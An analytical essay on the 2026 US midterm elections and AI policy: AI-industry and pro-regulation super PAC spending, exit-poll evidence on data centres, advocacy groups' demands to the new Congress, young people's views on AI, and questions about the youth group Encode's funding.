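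Both networks then largely avoided close contests. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from federal spending records that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, with two of its races still uncalled, and 10 of Public First's 17. The networks' choice of races explains most of this difference, since many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would probably have won anyway.

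In its allies' largest effort in a close general election, two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". On the other side, the political committee Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million against each of two candidates, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana. Both candidates lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

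The winners also did not always share their backers' views. Donalds came out in favour of state AI regulation. Hashim and Irwin reported that Leading the Future also spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and flipped six governorships to reach 30. The new House members include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the architects of major AI laws in California and Colorado. A Senate minority can still block most bills that lack 60 votes, so Democrats will usually need at least four Republican senators to get an AI bill to Trump, who could veto it.

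### AI in the exit polls

In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Other accounts say the question was about "AI and data centers". Under either wording, a voter angry about electricity bills and a voter afraid of losing control of AI could have given the same answer.

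People can also call several issues crucial, and the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one but still voted mainly for their own party. An exit poll can show a correlation between opinions and votes, but it cannot show how people would have voted if AI had never come up.

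A count of defeated politicians is no better as evidence. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored members of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost were "boosters". That would suggest that voters punished support for the industry only if boosters were less common among the Republicans who kept their seats. Newsweek also found Republicans far friendlier than Democrats to data centres, so a swing against the party for any reason would have removed many of the industry's supporters.

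Voters had many other reasons to swing. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump, and most voters it interviewed disapproved of his tariffs and of military action against Iran. Vice President JD Vance wrote that "the reason we lost is the war".

Voters under 30 split about evenly in the 2024 presidential election, but about 7 in 10 chose the Democrat for the House in 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Young Voters Broke For Democrats* (2026), which cites the AP Voter Poll. Only about 1 voter in 10 was under 30, but a 70–30 division in that group adds about four percentage points to the national margin compared with an even split, enough to decide close seats. However, about 6 in 10 of these voters said they wanted to express opposition to Trump, and pollsters attributed young men's shift to prices, housing and the war.

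Two-thirds of voters in the NBC poll expected AI to do society more harm than good, the clearest finding on AI itself. This gives politicians a reason to support some regulation, but they cannot tell from it whether voters want licensing, audits or a ban on companion chatbots. The youth-led group's four goals do not include data centres, the AI issue on which voters were most united.

### Requests to the next Congress

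Advocates quickly claimed a mandate. On 5 November, two days after the vote, more than 50 groups wrote to the Democratic leaders, Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative Hakeem Jeffries, about who should chair committees that handle AI. Encode was one of four organisations that led the effort, according to Bolden, in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*. The groups wanted chairs who would:

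- replace voluntary pledges with binding rules that protect workers, consumers and children;
- oppose federal preemption of stronger state laws;
- refuse money from industry-backed super PACs, such as Leading the Future.

The condition on state laws matches one of the October demands. The condition on money is harder to apply fairly, because Public First also gets much of its funding from an AI company. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that one of Public First's PACs spent more than $1.6 million helping Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission and has promised to regulate chatbots. Applying the condition to Public First would count against some of the strongest supporters of regulation, while applying it only to Leading the Future would make it mainly a test of a chair's policy views.

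Schumer and Jeffries did not immediately comment. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, made a similar case on 19 November. In a letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), he asked the candidates for Senate leader for a plan that included outside evaluations and clear accountability for AI companies. He also suggested a select committee on AI and a possible ban on recursive self-improvement.

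A select committee could give AI more attention and staff, but it would compete with existing committees for control of the subject. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint House-Senate committee. Schumer has not taken a public position on the idea.

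Others were concerned with how the Senate would work. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, recalled that Encode Justice had joined them in a 2023 letter asking Schumer to hold his AI meetings in public. He instead held nine closed forums, to which technology executives had extraordinary access. This matters in practice to youth groups because a small organisation that cannot get into a private meeting can still testify at a public hearing or respond to what companies say there.

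On 12 November, without waiting for the new Congress, four groups including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI asked a California court to stop five companies from developing and releasing new models, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. Their central claim is that developing systems with catastrophic risks is a public nuisance. Their request goes much further than the October demands, which could be met without a freeze.

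No lawmaker or company appears to have responded publicly to the October demands. Some politicians moved in the same direction, most clearly Trahan, who adopted floor preemption. But dozens of larger organisations had been asking for that since the summer, so the timing is weak evidence that the youth-led group influenced her.

### What young people say about AI

A youth-led group can speak from young people's experience without representing their opinions. The best test of whether it does represent them would be a poll that asked a random sample of young Americans about each of the four demands, including its downsides. The surveys that campaigners and journalists cite mostly cover other topics. For example, Common Sense Media and Pew measured how many teenagers use chatbots and for what.

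Opt-in surveys, which anyone who sees a link can answer, are a poor substitute. If 20% of young people felt strongly that governments should regulate AI, and they were four times as likely as other young people to fill in a survey about it, they would make up half of the respondents. Collecting more answers in the same way would not correct the error.

Other evidence comes from interviews, a workplace survey and two organised deliberations. The New Republic published interviews with members of Generation Z, born between 1997 and 2012, and cited a global survey by the consultancy Deloitte. *Gen(Z)AI* (Hayes and Linley-Mota, 2026) described the full Canadian youth assembly, which began with the chatbot forum. NPR's *Congress hasn't passed AI rules for schools* (2026) reported that American high-school students met in Boston in July, in a replica of the Senate chamber, to write an AI policy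 for schools.

| Evidence | Participants | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Republic interviews | Dozens of members of Generation Z | How they are responding to AI | Most use it selectively and with reservations; others campaign for rules or refuse to use it |
| Deloitte survey, 2026 | Generation Z and millennials worldwide | Work, money and AI | Nearly three-quarters use AI at work; almost a third say their employers are unprepared for the changes |
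| Gen(Z)AI, November 2025 to March 2026 | 100 Canadians aged 17 to 23, chosen by lottery | Chatbots, information integrity, data privacy and age assurance | Recommendations on all four subjects, including mandatory design rules for chatbots |
| Students First Act, July 2026 | 98 high-school students from all 50 states, chosen by school leaders | AI in schools | Passed 82–16 |

The Canadian assembly had the most careful method. Its organisers recruited nationally and chose participants by lottery to reflect the country's regions, languages and population. Participants worked in groups of about five to seven and revised their proposals before adopting them by modified consensus or majority vote. The organisers then put the recommendations online, where thousands more young Canadians could rank, support or challenge them.

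A lottery can still choose only from people willing to give up several days, and 100 participants are too few for precise estimates of national opinion. An assembly is good at showing which proposals young people support after they have learned about a subject and debated it. A poll measures first reactions, which are closer to what most voters act on.

The American students were a less representative group. School leaders are likely to pick confident pupils whom adults already trust, so the 84% majority does not show what teenagers in general think. But the students were free to shape the text. They had suggested many of the policies beforehand, debated dozens of them in subcommittees, and at times seemed about to reject the whole bill.

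Their act would ban AI on graded tests, let teachers require an oral defence of suspicious work, and have schools teach AI literacy as soon as students get classroom devices. It would also preserve students' and teachers' right to refuse to use AI, according to Langreo's (2026) *Students Created a National AI Policy Framework. Here’s What It Includes*. Many of the students feared that their classmates were letting AI do their thinking, a concern the Canadian chatbot forum had also raised.

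Protective design has the most support in this evidence. The Canadians wanted design rules for chatbots, and the Americans wanted limits on when AI could replace a pupil's own work. The Canadian forum on information integrity comes closest to the demand about digital fakes, but information integrity mostly concerns deception and largely leaves out sexual images.

Neither deliberation tested support for preventing catastrophic risk. The Canadian organisers chose the four subjects in advance, and wrote that debates about catastrophe had drawn policymakers' attention towards "speculative futures" and away from systems already in use. The absence of catastrophe from the recommendations therefore does not mean the participants dismissed it. Some young people clearly care about it. One of the New Republic's interviewees had led a campus chapter of PauseAI US, which wants to halt the development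 of frontier models.

The demand about state laws has no direct support here either. A Canadian assembly could not address American preemption, and the students in Boston were writing a national framework. Young people who want strong rules on chatbots might welcome them from either Congress or a state legislature.

Many young people care more about work and money than the October list suggests. The New Republic's interviewees worried about how beginners would learn a job if AI did the tasks they used to practise on. More than half of Deloitte's respondents were delaying major life decisions for financial reasons. In the CBS exit polls, a majority of young voters called the cost of living crucial to their vote. Hickenlooper mentioned young people's fears about entry-level jobs in his letter, but Semafor's summary of the October demands does not include them.

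An advocacy group may reasonably campaign on a neglected danger, or one it has expertise in, even if its generation worries more about other things. But it should then present its demands as the views of its members and supporters. Encode's founder, Revanur, is reluctant to speak for all young people.

### Donors and independence

In 2026 the student-run Stanford Review accused a network of effective altruists of engineering public support for a government-mandated slowdown of AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its donors prioritize AI risk. The article includes Encode in the network because two of Encode's disclosed funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, have ties to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a prominent donor to the movement.

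The article also reports that Encode gave organisational support to Pacing the Frontier, the July statement by AI company employees. In September, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post 18 minutes after the Wall Street Journal published an interview with him. His account was less than a week old and had no followers. Encode's Nathan Calvin was one of three people who reposted the announcement within 15 minutes.

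Calvin and others therefore probably knew about the announcement in advance. But planned publicity is ordinary in politics, and it does not show that donors gave the orders or that Coxon's warning was insincere. OpenAI admitted the break-in at Hugging Face, so campaigners did not invent it. The Review also concedes that the network's recommendations could reduce existential risk.

Whether money changed Encode's priorities is harder to establish. Revanur attributes the change to her experience with language models, but Encode wrote its 2023 letter on AI licensing with the Future of Life Institute, which the Review lists as one of Encode's funders. Grants that began before the letter might have encouraged the change, while later grants may have gone to a group that already agreed with the institute. The Review gives neither the dates nor the amounts of the grants, so its evidence is not enough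 to tell which happened.

Encode also has funders outside this network, such as the groups connected to Omidyar. The article contains no reply from Encode. Calvin denied in 2025 that Musk funded the group, but that denial does not address the influence of its actual donors.

Donors' interests are much clearer on the industry's side. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave Leading the Future a combined $50 million, and Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI, so strict rules could cost all of these donors money. OpenAI says the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, but Brockman still has a financial interest in the company.

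Public First deserves the same scrutiny. Anthropic has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, and Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending the money on elections. That condition limits Anthropic's direct role in campaigns, but its gifts can still free other donors' money for elections. The regulation Public First supports would impose some costs on Anthropic, but the company could also gain if the rules burdened its competitors more.

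Encode's known philanthropic funders have less obvious financial interests, though they may hold strong views about AI policy. Donor influence is a more serious problem for a youth group that presents its positions as young people's own than for a super PAC, which exists to advance its donors' aims and does not claim to represent a generation. This is true even if the youth group receives far less money. The dates, sizes and conditions of a group's grants would be better evidence of that influence than its donors' ties to a movement.
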